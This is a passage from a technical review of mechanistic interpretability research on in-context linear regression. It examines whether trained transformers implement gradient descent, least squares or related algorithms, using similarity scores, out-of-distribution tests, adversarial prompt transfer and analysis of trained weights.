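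Cosine similarity can also be much stricter than a comparison of predictions. On the hard problem in the last section, with both OLS coefficients equal to 1, the mean squared difference between the predictions of two gradient steps and OLS is about 1% of the labels' variance, but the cosine of their weight vectors is 0.72. The cosine gives both directions equal weight, even when the inputs barely vary along one of them. But on the easy problem, the cosine is exactly 1 even though gradient descent's coefficients are 4% too small.

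For a single layer of linear attention on ten-dimensional tasks, von Oswald and colleagues found almost perfect agreement with one gradient step on all three scores. The agreement was worse for other networks:

- The sensitivities of linear attention networks with two or more layers moved away from those of plain gradient descent during training and aligned much better with GD++.
- A single softmax layer with one head had a higher loss than one gradient step and much poorer alignment. A second head improved both, but the match was still less precise than for linear attention.
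- Adding LayerNorm, a standard component that rescales each token's vector, also raised the loss and lowered the alignment. With two layers the alignment was high, yet the loss was still worse than that of two gradient steps.

Two linear predictors have the same weights up to scale only if their cosine is 1. If a curve levels off even slightly below 1, the network does not compute exactly the gradient descent prediction. This rules out exact behavioral equivalence with plain gradient descent for the deeper networks and the softmax layers, and therefore any stronger kind of exact equivalence.

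A score below 1 doesn't rule out an approximate version of the claim, because a network that ran gradient descent with small arithmetic errors would also score below 1. This explanation is plausible for the softmax layer. When its inputs are small, the exponential $e^{k^\top q}$ is about $1+k^\top q$, so softmax attention computes roughly the dot product that gradient descent needs plus an unwanted constant. A second head can subtract the constant, which fits the improvement that von Oswald and colleagues saw. The explanation doesn't work for the deeper linear networks, because they predict better than plain gradient descent and arithmetic errors would be unlikely to improve their predictions.

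A cosine of 1 between the sensitivities would not show that the transformer runs gradient descent. Two procedures can make the same predictions on every prompt and still compute them differently, as Newton's method and gradient descent do in the last section. A softmax layer also isn't linear in the query, so matching sensitivities at the tested queries wouldn't guarantee matching predictions at other queries.

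### Similarity of errors

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with eight heads per layer on the 20-dimensional problems of Garg and colleagues. For each sequence, they list the network's errors after each number of examples from 1 to 40, make the same list for a candidate algorithm, and take the cosine of the two lists. The similarity of errors is the average of this cosine over sequences. They also score the similarity of induced weights, which is the average cosine between weight vectors fitted to the outputs of the network and the candidate. They state that transformers don't explicitly learn such a vector.

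For each method, the paper reports the number of steps that gives the highest similarity. The table shows that highest similarity for the transformer's last layer, on standard Gaussian inputs and on ill-conditioned inputs whose variance is 100 times larger in half of the directions than in the other half.

| Candidate | Errors, standard inputs | Induced weights, standard inputs | Errors, ill-conditioned inputs | Induced weights, ill-conditioned inputs |
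|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Newton | 0.994 | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.935 |
| Gradient descent | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.933 |

On standard inputs, Newton's method matches the transformer better by one score and gradient descent by the other. The same reversal appears in a network with one head per layer. On ill-conditioned inputs, where gradient descent needs thousands of steps, the gap is 0.002 on both scores. These scores are no reason to prefer either method. Fu and colleagues instead base their case on how the best-matching number of steps grows from layer to layer, which is evidence about intermediate layers, not final predictions.

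The similarity of errors can also mislead because both sets of errors are computed by subtracting the same true labels. Any two methods that predict values near zero will therefore look alike. Suppose the labels are 1 and 2, one method predicts 0.1 and −0.1, and another predicts −0.1 and 0.1. The predictions are exact opposites, but the errors are (−0.9, −2.1) and (−1.1, −1.9), with a cosine of 0.993.

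This seems to have happened in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, who trained a separate output layer to read a prediction from each layer of the transformer. For the first two layers, the errors have a similarity of about 0.95 with those of a single gradient step, but the induced weights have similarities of 0.07 and roughly zero. So a similarity of 0.95 can come from a layer that has learned almost nothing about the task.

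Good predictors also get high scores for a reason unrelated to their algorithms. With five examples in 20 dimensions, no method can find the part of the true weight vector that lies outside the five directions the examples cover. OLS, gradient descent from zero and Newton's method all set that part to zero, so they make the same error on it. After 20 examples, methods that have converged make almost no error. The cosine therefore depends mostly on the early errors that none of these methods could avoid.

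### How close are the candidates to each other?

The meaning of a similarity of 0.99 depends on what a different algorithm would have scored. In the table, the network has error similarities of 0.994 and 0.987 with Newton's method and gradient descent, so the two methods must have an average similarity of at least 0.96 with each other. This follows because the squared distance between vectors scaled to length 1 is twice the difference between 1 and their cosine, and two points that are both close to a third must be close to each other. The true figure could be much higher, since both methods converge to OLS.

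The same check matters for the 0.01 threshold in the work of Akyürek and colleagues. With 40 examples in eight dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the eigenvalues roughly between 0.31 and 2.1. Eight gradient steps with the best fixed step size then come within 0.01 of OLS, and a 16-layer network could run 16 steps at one per layer. With only eight examples, gradient descent would typically need far more steps, so agreement with OLS on those prompts better distinguishes OLS from gradient descent.

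Fu and colleagues compared known algorithms with each other to find out how many steps of one method match a given number of steps of another. But for interpreting a final score, the useful number is the score that OLS, ridge regression or gradient descent would get in the network's place. If one of them scores about as high as the network, the score can't distinguish the network from that algorithm.

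Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM as a baseline. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a limited memory forward. Its errors have a cosine similarity of 0.920 with those of Newton's method. But its predictions don't improve from layer to layer, as they would if successive layers carried out Newton iterations, and its error is much higher than the transformer's. So a cosine similarity above 0.9 is evidently easy to get on this problem.

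### Tuning the candidates

Gradient descent's predictions depend on its step size and number of steps, and ridge regression's depend on its penalty, so some tuning is unavoidable. A badly tuned candidate would match the transformer poorly even if its algorithm were the right one, but tuning also makes it easier for any candidate to match.

Von Oswald and colleagues chose the step size for one-step gradient descent by minimizing its loss on 10,000 tasks, not by fitting it to the network's outputs, which would have been worse. Even so, this tuning pushes gradient descent toward the same optimum that training pushes the network toward. If their excess losses are $a$ and $b$, the average squared difference between their predictions is at most $(\sqrt a+\sqrt b)^2$. When both excess losses are 0.001, that bound is 0.004, whatever algorithms they use.

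Fu and colleagues choose the number of steps that maximizes the similarity, searching up to 23 Newton iterations or 1,300 gradient steps on standard inputs. The resulting score can't be lower than the score at any step count in that range fixed in advance. Their summary table gives a similarity of 0.957 between the transformer and gradient descent, while the search reaches 0.987 for the last layer. The difference presumably comes from the number of steps, and it is about four times as large as the gap between the scores for Newton's method and gradient descent in the search.

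Candidates with more adjustable numbers have an advantage. On the hard problem in the last section, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, two gradient steps of size 1 recovered only 2% of the weaker coefficient. If the two steps may have different sizes, the recovered fraction is

$$1-(1-\eta_1 s)(1-\eta_2 s)$$

With step sizes of 1 and 100, this is 1 for both eigenvalues, so two gradient steps reproduce OLS exactly. With step sizes of about 1.0 and 19.2, they reproduce ridge regression with a penalty of 0.04. A researcher who allowed the step sizes to be tuned this way could report that a network running either OLS or ridge regression "matches two steps of gradient descent".

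Prompts with varying eigenvalues limit this freedom, because the same step sizes have to work for all of them. But it is still a concern for the five-layer linear network, where von Oswald and colleagues tuned a separate step size and input transformation for each layer. This gave GD++ ten additional parameters, and it aligned almost perfectly with the network. Ten parameters can't memorize the thousands of fresh tasks used for testing, but the near-perfect score may still come more from their flexibility than from the form of GD++. Testing this would require giving a rival method ten parameters as well. The result for the two-layer network that applies the same layer twice is more convincing because it needed only one extra parameter.

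### Averages over typical prompts

All these scores are averages over randomly drawn prompts. Suppose a network matches OLS exactly on 999 of 1,000 prompts and differs by three standard deviations of the labels on the last one. Its SPD is 0.009, which would pass the 0.01 threshold. If the candidates differ mainly on that kind of prompt, the average discards nearly all the relevant evidence.

Plotting agreement against the number of examples can reveal differences that an average over all prompt lengths hides. When Fu and colleagues plot the similarity of induced weights this way, the transformer's similarity to OLS dips at around 20 examples, the same as the number of dimensions, but its similarity to Newton's method does not. The dip may occur because with 20 examples some eigenvalues are close to zero, and neither the transformer nor a limited number of Newton iterations fully fits the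 coefficients in those directions. Fu and colleagues instead suggest double descent, a peak in the error of least squares when the numbers of examples and dimensions are equal. That is less likely, because 20 examples determine the weights completely when the labels have no noise, and exact OLS then has no such peak.

Even at a fixed number of examples, an overall average mixes easy and hard prompts. An experimenter could draw a million ordinary prompts, keep the few thousand on which the candidates disagree most, and score the network only on those. This test requires no change to the training distribution. It can't separate procedures that agree on every prompt, but it would be far more sensitive than an overall average to the difference between gradient descent and ridge regression.

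### Where the scores do help

Poor agreement is easier to interpret than good agreement. If a network's predictions differ from a candidate algorithm's by much more than rounding error, the network does not run that algorithm with those settings. Akyürek and colleagues could rule out nearest-neighbor averaging for their large network, and a single gradient step even for their one-layer network. Von Oswald and colleagues turned to GD++ because they could rule out plain gradient descent for their multi-layer networks from the scores.

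Scoring several rivals side by side also guards against a number that is high only because the problem is easy. Fu and colleagues include online gradient descent, which takes one step on each new example and never returns to the earlier ones:

| Network | Iterative Newton | Gradient descent | Online gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.806 |
| LSTM | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.954 |

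The tasks and candidates are the same in both rows, but online gradient descent is the worst match for the transformer and the best for the LSTM, so the scores depend on the network as well as the problem. The result makes sense because an LSTM has limited memory and can't go back over the examples, while a transformer can attend to all of them. A separate test supports this. When earlier examples reappear as queries, the LSTM is more accurate on recent ones than on old ones, and the transformer forgets much less.

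Agreement is also stronger evidence when both predictors are far from the optimum. One gradient step predicts poorly with ten examples in ten dimensions, and the single linear layer of von Oswald and colleagues makes the same poor predictions. Closeness to the best prediction can't explain that match, but the layer's limits might, because it can only add up products of its inputs and has few other ways to do well.

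For deep networks near the optimum, side-by-side scores can at best identify a family of methods. Conjugate gradient, which chooses each step so that it doesn't undo the progress of earlier ones, also reaches an error similarity of 0.994 with the last layer of the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained. BFGS, which estimates the inverse matrix from successive gradients, tracks the layers in much the same way as Newton's method. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient.

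## Testing the network on inputs unlike its training data

The scores in the last section average over prompts like those in training, where the candidate algorithms barely differ. Unfamiliar prompts can separate them, because a textbook formula gives a prediction for every input. Without noise, and with examples that cover all the dimensions, OLS predicts the query's label exactly, whatever the inputs' length or direction, so a network that runs OLS must too. Training doesn't guarantee that a network will do this on unfamiliar prompts, because the training loss depends only on prompts from the training distribution.

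Agreement on unfamiliar prompts would therefore be strong evidence for a candidate. The training objective explains why networks come close to OLS on ordinary prompts, but it can't explain a match on prompts that never affected the loss. Disagreement shows that the network doesn't compute the candidate's formula on those prompts, but the network may still run a version of the same algorithm with parameters that suit only the training data.

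Not every study runs such a test. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), which constructs a transformer that outputs the least squares estimate, draws its test queries from the same distribution as the training inputs. Theory can't yet replace the test, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists as an open problem whether in-context learning can be proven to extend to tasks outside the training mixture.

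### Inputs outside the training subspace

The most direct test comes from Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, a workshop paper accepted for an oral presentation at the ICML 2025 Workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models. They kept the setup of Garg and colleagues, with 20 dimensions, 40 examples, no noise and a 12-layer transformer modeled on GPT-2, but projected every training input onto a random 10-dimensional subspace. The weight vectors still had all 20 dimensions. In three dimensions, this would be like training a network only on vectors that lie flat on a table and then testing it on vectors that point straight up.

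Hill and colleagues tested the network on prompts with inputs from the training subspace, the perpendicular 10-dimensional subspace, and the full space. OLS handles all three. The transformer did well inside the training subspace, but its error rose sharply outside it. When they blended the two kinds of input, the error grew gradually as the share from outside the training subspace increased. Training for two or three times as long did not appreciably change the transformer's performance.

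The transformer isn't simply running OLS on the familiar part of each input and ignoring the rest. Hill and colleagues compared the transformer with projected OLS, which removes everything outside the training subspace and then fits the labels with what remains. Projected OLS also makes errors on blended inputs, because the labels still depend on the part it removed, but its errors differed from the transformer's.

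Hill and colleagues also found that the transformer differed from ordinary least squares (OLS) inside the training subspace. With few examples, all the methods made similar errors. Once there were more examples than dimensions, the error of OLS was several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's. They conclude that transformers don't emulate least squares even on familiar prompts.

This result rules out exact OLS, but the size of the gap is weaker evidence than it seems. OLS's only error here is rounding error, so almost any approximation will be orders of magnitude worse. The ridge regression baseline's error was also far above that of OLS, and the error of gradient descent with one step per layer would be too. With 40 examples in ten dimensions, the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix range from about 0.25 to 2.25, and 12 steps of the best fixed size leave up to 7% of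 a coefficient unfitted. That can produce an error of up to 0.5% of the labels' variance. Garg and colleagues saw the same kind of gap and still described their transformer as performing comparably to OLS. Its error of 0.0006 is close to zero on a linear scale, and the gap looks large only on a logarithmic one.

### A gradient step can fail in the same way

Hill and colleagues claim that OLS, gradient descent and similar rules can't explain how transformers generalize. That is right for the exact rules, but it doesn't follow for an algorithm whose parameters must be learned. The argument for this distinction doesn't come from any paper discussed here.

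Take a single linear attention layer that predicts

$$\hat y_{\text{query}} = x_{\text{query}}^\top\,\Gamma\,\frac{X^\top y}{n}$$

where $\Gamma$ is a learned 20-by-20 matrix. If $\Gamma$ is a number times the identity matrix, this is one plain gradient step from zero. With other choices of $\Gamma$, it is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, the form that theorems in the next section derive for trained one-layer networks. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $\Gamma$ is

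$$2\,(\hat y_{\text{query}} - y_{\text{query}})\;x_{\text{query}}\left(\frac{X^\top y}{n}\right)^{\!\top}$$

Suppose every training input lies in a 10-dimensional subspace $A$. Then $x_{\text{query}}$ and $X^\top y/n$ also lie in $A$, the latter because it is a weighted sum of inputs. If the first ten coordinate axes span $A$, the gradient is zero outside the upper left 10-by-10 block of $\Gamma$. The other 300 entries never affect a prediction during training, so they keep their initial values, or shrink toward zero if training penalizes large weights.

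By symmetry, the best choice for the trained block is some number $\gamma$ times the identity. With standard Gaussian inputs in $q$ dimensions, the layer's mean squared error as a share of the labels' variance is

$$\gamma^2\,\frac{n+q+1}{n} - 2\gamma + 1$$

which is smallest at $\gamma = n/(n+q+1)$. With 40 examples and ten dimensions, that is 40/51, or about 0.78. The table compares this layer with OLS and with a plain gradient step of the same size, assuming that the untrained entries of $\Gamma$ are zero.

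| Method | Error inside $A$ | Error outside $A$ | Error on the full space |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain gradient step | 22% | 22% | 37% |
| Preconditioned step with $\Gamma$ fitted inside $A$ | 22% | 100% | 68% |

The fitted layer takes a gradient step on every prompt. Its predictions exactly match those of the plain gradient step inside the training subspace, but it fails completely outside it. If the untrained entries kept random initial values instead of zero, the average error outside would be above 100%. So the failure that Hill and colleagues found rules out plain gradient descent with the same settings on all inputs, but not preconditioned gradient descent with a fitted matrix.

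Their 12-layer transformer has a similar problem before its first attention layer. A network of this type multiplies each input by a learned matrix before passing it to the first layer. If the training inputs have no component outside $A$, training has little effect on how the matrix maps such components. It may have had some effect here, because the labels pass through the same matrix and an early phase of training set some input coordinates to zero. But any component outside $A$ would still pass through a largely untrained map, so even a perfect regression algorithm in the later layers would receive scrambled data. This could also explain why the network doesn't match projected OLS, which removes that component instead of scrambling it.

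A fairer test would fit the candidates on the restricted inputs as well. An experimenter could train the matrix of a preconditioned gradient step on inputs from $A$ and compare its errors outside $A$ with the transformer's. The experimenter could also change how much the inputs vary in each direction without introducing new directions, as in the ill-conditioned problems discussed earlier.

### Restricted weights and rescaled inputs

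Hill and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, leaving the inputs unrestricted and confining the training weight vectors to a 10-dimensional subspace. The results were nearly the same. The network did poorly on tasks with weights in the perpendicular subspace, even though weight vectors never appear in a prompt.

Here training does provide a signal about the other directions, which favors ignoring them. If the weights always lie in $A$, the part of each input outside $A$ has no effect on its label. The best prediction therefore comes from projecting the inputs onto $A$ before fitting, which needs only ten examples instead of 20. The networks seem to use this. When Hill and colleagues tried subspaces of dimension 5, 10 and 15, the error leveled off after about as many examples as the subspace had dimensions. For the one-layer model above, the best $\Gamma$ is about 0.78 on $A$ and exactly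 zero elsewhere, so a layer that minimizes the training loss has to fail on the new tasks.

*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) reports that its trained networks had lower error than OLS and matched the ridge or weighted regression that was optimal for the distribution of training tasks. Such a network runs something close to a textbook method, but tuned to its training distribution, so its advantage over OLS should disappear or reverse on tasks from a sufficiently different distribution.

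Another experiment multiplied all the inputs by a constant between 0.5 and 10. The errors of OLS and ridge regression stayed nearly constant, while those of transformers trained at a single scale grew rapidly. This is evidence that the transformers don't run OLS, but gradient descent with a fixed step size would fail too. Doubling the inputs makes every eigenvalue of $H$ four times as large. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions and the best step size for unscaled inputs, the gap to the OLS solution along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue then grows almost sevenfold at each step. For one gradient step from zero, doubling the inputs multiplies the prediction by eight, while the correct label only doubles.

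Training on inputs at scales 1, 2 and 3 substantially reduced the problem. It would be hard to reach accurate predictions at all three scales with 12 steps of plain gradient descent at one fixed step size, because a step small enough for scale 3 makes little progress at scale 1. A network that is accurate at all three would have to adjust its steps to the size of the inputs or use a different method.

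Hill and colleagues mention that Garg and colleagues saw similar results when they rescaled only the query. That experiment tests more of the candidate algorithms, because OLS, ridge regression and gradient descent, with or without a preconditioner, all multiply the query by a weight vector that depends only on the examples. Rescaling the query should therefore leave their error relative to the label unchanged. If a network's relative error grows with the query's length, the network departs from all of these methods at those lengths.

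### Failure on new inputs and memorization

In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of whether language-based models can replace specialized ones, Rezaee (2026) takes the results of Hill and colleagues as consistent with memorization instead of the execution of an algorithm. The results are consistent with memorization but don't favor it, because the one-layer model shows the same kind of failure and stores only a matrix, not training prompts or tasks.

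Inside the training subspace, the network also succeeds on weight vectors that were not in its training data. Garg and colleagues argued that their own network, which had the same dimensions, was not relying on memorized prompts. The inputs of a prompt with 40 examples have 800 dimensions in total, so the chance that training included a similar prompt is negligible. The argument also applies here, because restricting each input to a ten-dimensional subspace still leaves 400 dimensions.

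Evidence of memorization would have to show that predictions depend on particular training data. Raventós and colleagues provided this kind of evidence for networks trained on few tasks. Hill and colleagues could run a similar test by training on a fixed set of weight vectors inside the subspace and checking whether the errors outside it are biased toward those vectors. Rezaee's review itself argues that matching a specialized model's accuracy shows at most that a network behaves like that model under the conditions tested. By the same reasoning, a failure under new conditions doesn't identify the mechanism behind it.

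### The spectral signature

Hill and colleagues looked inside their networks for signs of the failure. For each prompt, they computed the singular value decomposition of the vectors at the input positions just before the output layer. This finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the vectors' total size lies along each. On familiar prompts, most of the total size lay along two directions, which were almost the same for every prompt. They call these two directions a spectral signature. On unfamiliar prompts, the size was spread over more directions, and the leading directions changed from prompt to prompt.

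To measure how reliable the signature is, they compared each prompt's two leading directions with a reference pair and marked out the range that should contain 95% of familiar prompts:

| Network | Prompts inside the training subspace | Prompts in the perpendicular subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the subspace | 94% within range | 19% within range |
| Trained on the full space | 91% within range | 93% within range |

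The perpendicular prompts disturb the restricted network, which never trained on such inputs, but not the second network, so the prompts aren't unusual in themselves. Keeping only the two stable directions preserved most of the restricted network's output. Its predictions changed by a mean squared difference of 0.195, compared with a variance of 10 for the labels of ordinary prompts in the subspace.

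The signature could help detect unfamiliar inputs, but it provides little evidence about which algorithm produced the final vectors. A fixed output layer computes the network's single output number by reading the final vector along one direction. Any accurate algorithm has to write its answer along that direction, so we should expect a few stable directions in the last layer whether the network runs OLS, gradient descent or something else. Consistent with this, the two leading directions on familiar prompts accounted for about 90% of the squared length of the output layer's weight vector, compared with 35% on perpendicular prompts.

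Hill and colleagues also report that prompts with a stronger signature had lower error. They computed this correlation over familiar and unfamiliar prompts together. Since the unfamiliar prompts had a weak signature and high error, the difference between the two groups could produce the correlation even if signature strength and error were unrelated within each group.

### Prompts that mislead one model but not another

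An experimenter can also search for prompts on which a network gives wrong answers. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered a few examples in a prompt so that a model would give a chosen wrong answer, then gave the same prompt to other models. Models that compute the same function must give the same wrong answer, so if another model answers differently, the two are not behaviorally equivalent on that prompt, even if they agree closely on ordinary ones.

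They used noiseless problems of the same size as Hill and colleagues did, and began with networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The altered prompts transferred well between networks with three or six layers, but transfer became steadily worse as the networks grew deeper. Prompts that misled one large network often failed to produce the chosen answer in another, although the two performed similarly on ordinary prompts.

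If two large networks give different answers to the same altered prompt, at most one of them can match a given algorithm on that prompt. So no single algorithm with fixed settings can describe how all the networks from this training procedure behave on all inputs.

Anwar and colleagues then gave GPT-2-style transformers prompts designed to make a single linear attention layer, which takes one preconditioned gradient step, output chosen wrong answers. The prompts increased the transformers' errors but didn't produce the chosen answers, whatever their depth. The researchers conclude that these transformers don't implement one step of gradient descent, which ordinary prompts had already shown for deep transformers. They didn't test gradient descent with many steps, so the result doesn't count against it.

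When Anwar and colleagues altered the inputs of a few examples to mislead OLS, some of the transformers made similar predictions to OLS on the same prompts. The 16-layer transformer's predictions consistently differed from those of OLS, and those of the two-layer and 12-layer transformers sometimes did. When they instead altered the inputs to mislead a transformer, OLS and the transformer disagreed much more. In both cases, the disagreement grew as the chosen answer moved further from the correct one.

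One would expect this asymmetry if some of the transformers approximate OLS. Suppose a network computes the OLS prediction plus an error that is tiny on ordinary prompts. A search against the network will tend to find prompts on which that error is large, and there is no reason to expect those prompts to work on OLS or on a second network with different errors. OLS has no approximation error to exploit, so prompts found by searching against it should also work on a network that stays close to OLS. Anwar and colleagues draw the related conclusion that transformers probably have weaknesses that OLS lacks.

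The paper's introduction describes the transformers' behavior on unfamiliar prompts as "mechanistically distinct" from gradient descent and OLS. The discussion of limitations is more careful, calling the transfer analysis non-mechanistic and leaving open whether the networks run different algorithms or the same algorithm with different parameters. The experiments compare outputs, so they support only this weaker conclusion. But they rule out exact behavioral equivalence with OLS for the networks whose predictions differed from those of OLS.

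### Unfamiliar kinds of function

The true function in the tests so far has always been linear, so OLS would have got it right. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a GPT-2 model examples of kinds of function that were not in its training data. The model sometimes had difficulty learning them. Its performance resembled that of a procedure that uses gradient descent to fit a function of a kind seen in training to the examples.

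Suppose a network has trained only on linear functions without a constant term, and its prompt contains the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with their squares 1, 4 and 9. The best line through the origin has a slope of 36/14, or about 2.57. A network that fits this line will predict about 10.3 for the input 4, where the correct answer is 16. OLS gives the same wrong answer, so this failure is not evidence against the network using OLS. A failure on linear functions with new inputs would be.

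Wang and colleagues trained a model on several kinds of task and found that it tended to use whichever kind of function gave a low error on the test prompt. Both results concern which functions a network can fit and don't identify how it fits them, since gradient descent run to convergence, Newton's method and the closed formula would all give the slope of 2.57 in the example above.

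## Comparing trained weights and intermediate layers with candidate algorithms

Researchers can't use outputs to distinguish procedures that give the same prediction on every prompt, so they also compare a network's weights and intermediate layers with a candidate algorithm. This works best for a single linear attention layer, because it has few weights and a short formula describes everything it does.

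### The weights of one gradient step

The first section showed that one linear attention layer can make the same prediction as one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues write out weights that do this. The token of example $j$ is the vector $(x_j, y_j)$, and the query's token is $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$. For a step from zero, the matrices are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{n} I$$

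The keys and queries keep the input and drop the label, while the values keep the label and flip its sign. The layer leaves the inputs alone and changes every label slot:

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_j)$$

The subtracted term is the prediction for $x_j$ after one gradient step, so each label becomes the remaining error. The query's slot changes from 0 to the negative of the prediction, and the read-out multiplies it by −1.

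A second layer with the same weights then takes a second gradient step, because it works on the remaining errors. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the inputs are 1 and 2, the labels are 3 and 6, and the step size is 0.2. The first layer turns the labels into 1.5 and 3, and the second turns them into 0.75 and 1.5. For a query of 4, the slot goes from 0 to −6 and then to −9. These are the negatives of the predictions from gradient descent's successive weights, 1.5 and 2.25, although no token stores either weight.

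### Do trained weights match?

Different weights can give the same function, so trained weights need to be adjusted before they are compared with constructed ones. Only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output, and multiplying one by a constant while dividing the other by it changes nothing. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore rescaled the two trained products, which then looked the same as the constructed ones when plotted. They also averaged the trained and constructed products entry by entry, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the trained and constructed layers.

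A trained layer and a constructed one can give the same outputs even when a layer with the average of their weights does not. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by $ab$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$ after training and $a = b = 1$ in the construction. Both versions multiply by 1, but averaging their weights gives $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$, which multiplies the input by 1.125.

Part of the match comes from the starting weights, though. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) points out that only the last row of $PW_V$ and all but the last column of $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the prediction, because the query's label slot holds a zero. With ten-dimensional inputs, that is 121 of 242 entries. The other 121 get no training signal and stay near their initial values, which were tiny in these experiments. The construction has zeros in the same places, so these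 entries would match closely whatever the layer learned. The informative part of the match is the 10-by-10 block that multiplies the examples' inputs by the query's, which training turned into a multiple of the identity matrix.

The weights also support the explanation of why a softmax layer needs a second head. Von Oswald and colleagues found unwanted off-diagonal entries in this block of each head. These entries had nearly opposite values in the two heads, so they almost canceled when added together.

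### What training provably finds

A single linear attention layer has few alternatives to a gradient step. Its prediction is a sum over the examples, and multiplying out each term gives products that contain no label, one label or two labels. When $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, as in Gaussian tasks, only the products with one label can help. Flipping the sign of $w$ flips the correct answer but leaves the other products unchanged, so they only add error. What remains always has the form

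$$\hat y_{\text{query}} = x_{\text{query}}^\top\,\Gamma\,\frac{X^\top y}{n}$$

which is one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero. The architecture and the symmetry of the tasks therefore settle the form of the answer before training starts, and training only has to choose the matrix $\Gamma$.

*One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that a plain gradient step minimizes the training loss. *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that the minimum is a preconditioned step when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Both theorems describe the minimum, but training might not reach it because the loss is not convex.

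Zhang and colleagues proved that training does reach it, under these assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian with a fixed covariance matrix $\Lambda$, the weight vectors are standard Gaussian, and the labels have no noise.
- Training follows gradient flow (infinitely small steps) on the average loss over infinitely many tasks.
- The initial weights are small and have a special form. $PW_V$ is zero except for its last entry, and $W_K^\top W_Q$ is zero except for a symmetric block with no negative eigenvalues.

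If the training prompts have $N$ examples, the trained layer's prediction on a prompt with $M$ examples is

$$\hat y_{\text{query}} = x_{\text{query}}^\top \Big(\Lambda + \frac{1}{N}\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I\Big)^{-1} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the input variances. Real training breaks all the assumptions about the procedure. The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues suggest that this matters little, since they got the same kind of layer with finite batches, an ordinary optimizer, small random starting weights and uniformly distributed inputs. Some of their runs made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped.

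The formula also predicts an error that persists however many examples the layer gets at test time. With standard Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions, multiplying by the matrix inverse means multiplying by $N/(N+d+1)$. For a layer trained on 40 examples in 20 dimensions, this is 40/61, or about 0.66. Given a million examples at test time, the average of $y_i x_i$ is almost exactly $w$, yet the layer still predicts only 66% of the correct label. OLS would be exact after 20 examples. Zhang and colleagues show that such a layer also fails when the inputs' covariance changes, even if the training prompts had many different covariances, because it applies the same matrix to every prompt. Large nonlinear transformers did better in their experiments, so the one-layer result doesn't describe them.

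### One formula, several descriptions

Theory and experiment agree that one linear layer trained on standard Gaussian inputs predicts $\eta\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$, with the factor $1/n$ absorbed into $\eta$. Calling this "gradient descent" is a choice, because the formula has at least three other standard descriptions.

A simple associative memory stores a label $y_i$ under an input $x_i$ by adding $y_i x_i$ to a running total. It looks up a label by taking the dot product of the total with a new input. If the stored inputs are perpendicular and have length 1, looking up a stored input returns its exact label. Otherwise, the labels of similar inputs get mixed in. For one linear layer, this memory computes the same sum as von Oswald and colleagues' mechanism, although they contrast their mechanism with accounts based on associative memory.

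A **kernel smoother** predicts a label by adding up the known labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query, and usually divides by the total weight. The layer skips this division, so its version is unnormalized. It measures similarity with the dot product, so its weights can be negative.

When the inputs average zero, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$ estimates the covariance between the inputs and the label, which for a linear function is $\Lambda w$. Multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$ gives $w$. The layer that Zhang and colleagues derive multiplies the same estimate by a matrix close to $\Lambda^{-1}$ that it learned in training. This is OLS with the prompt's own $X^\top X/n$ replaced by a typical value from training, so the layer fails when the input covariance changes.

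Experiments on the layer's outputs can't distinguish these descriptions, because they all give the same output for every prompt. The order of the arithmetic doesn't help much either. Attention usually computes the similarities $x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$ first, as a kernel smoother would, but software can run the same trained weights by summing $y_i x_i$ first, which looks more like a memory or a gradient.

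The descriptions suggest different things about deeper networks. Von Oswald and colleagues accept the kernel smoother reading for one layer but call it limited, because deeper networks change the labels from layer to layer and so minimize a loss step by step. But smoothing the remaining errors again, an established statistical method that John Tukey called twicing, gives the same numbers as a second gradient step, which weakens their objection.

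They also tested whether the trained layer works as a reusable learning rule by applying it up to 50 times in a row, though it was trained for only one application. Its predictions quickly diverged, as did those of gradient descent with the step size tuned for a single step. When they multiplied both updates by 0.75, both losses fell steadily and were the same. However, this result depends on their choice of a minus sign in the read-out. With a plus sign, a trained layer would predict equally well after one pass, but repeating it would add each prediction to the label instead of subtracting it. A layer that predicts accurately after one pass is therefore not necessarily a usable step of gradient descent.

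### GD++ and its tuned parameter

GD++ is the variant that von Oswald and colleagues needed to match deeper linear attention networks. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X^\top X)\,x_j$$

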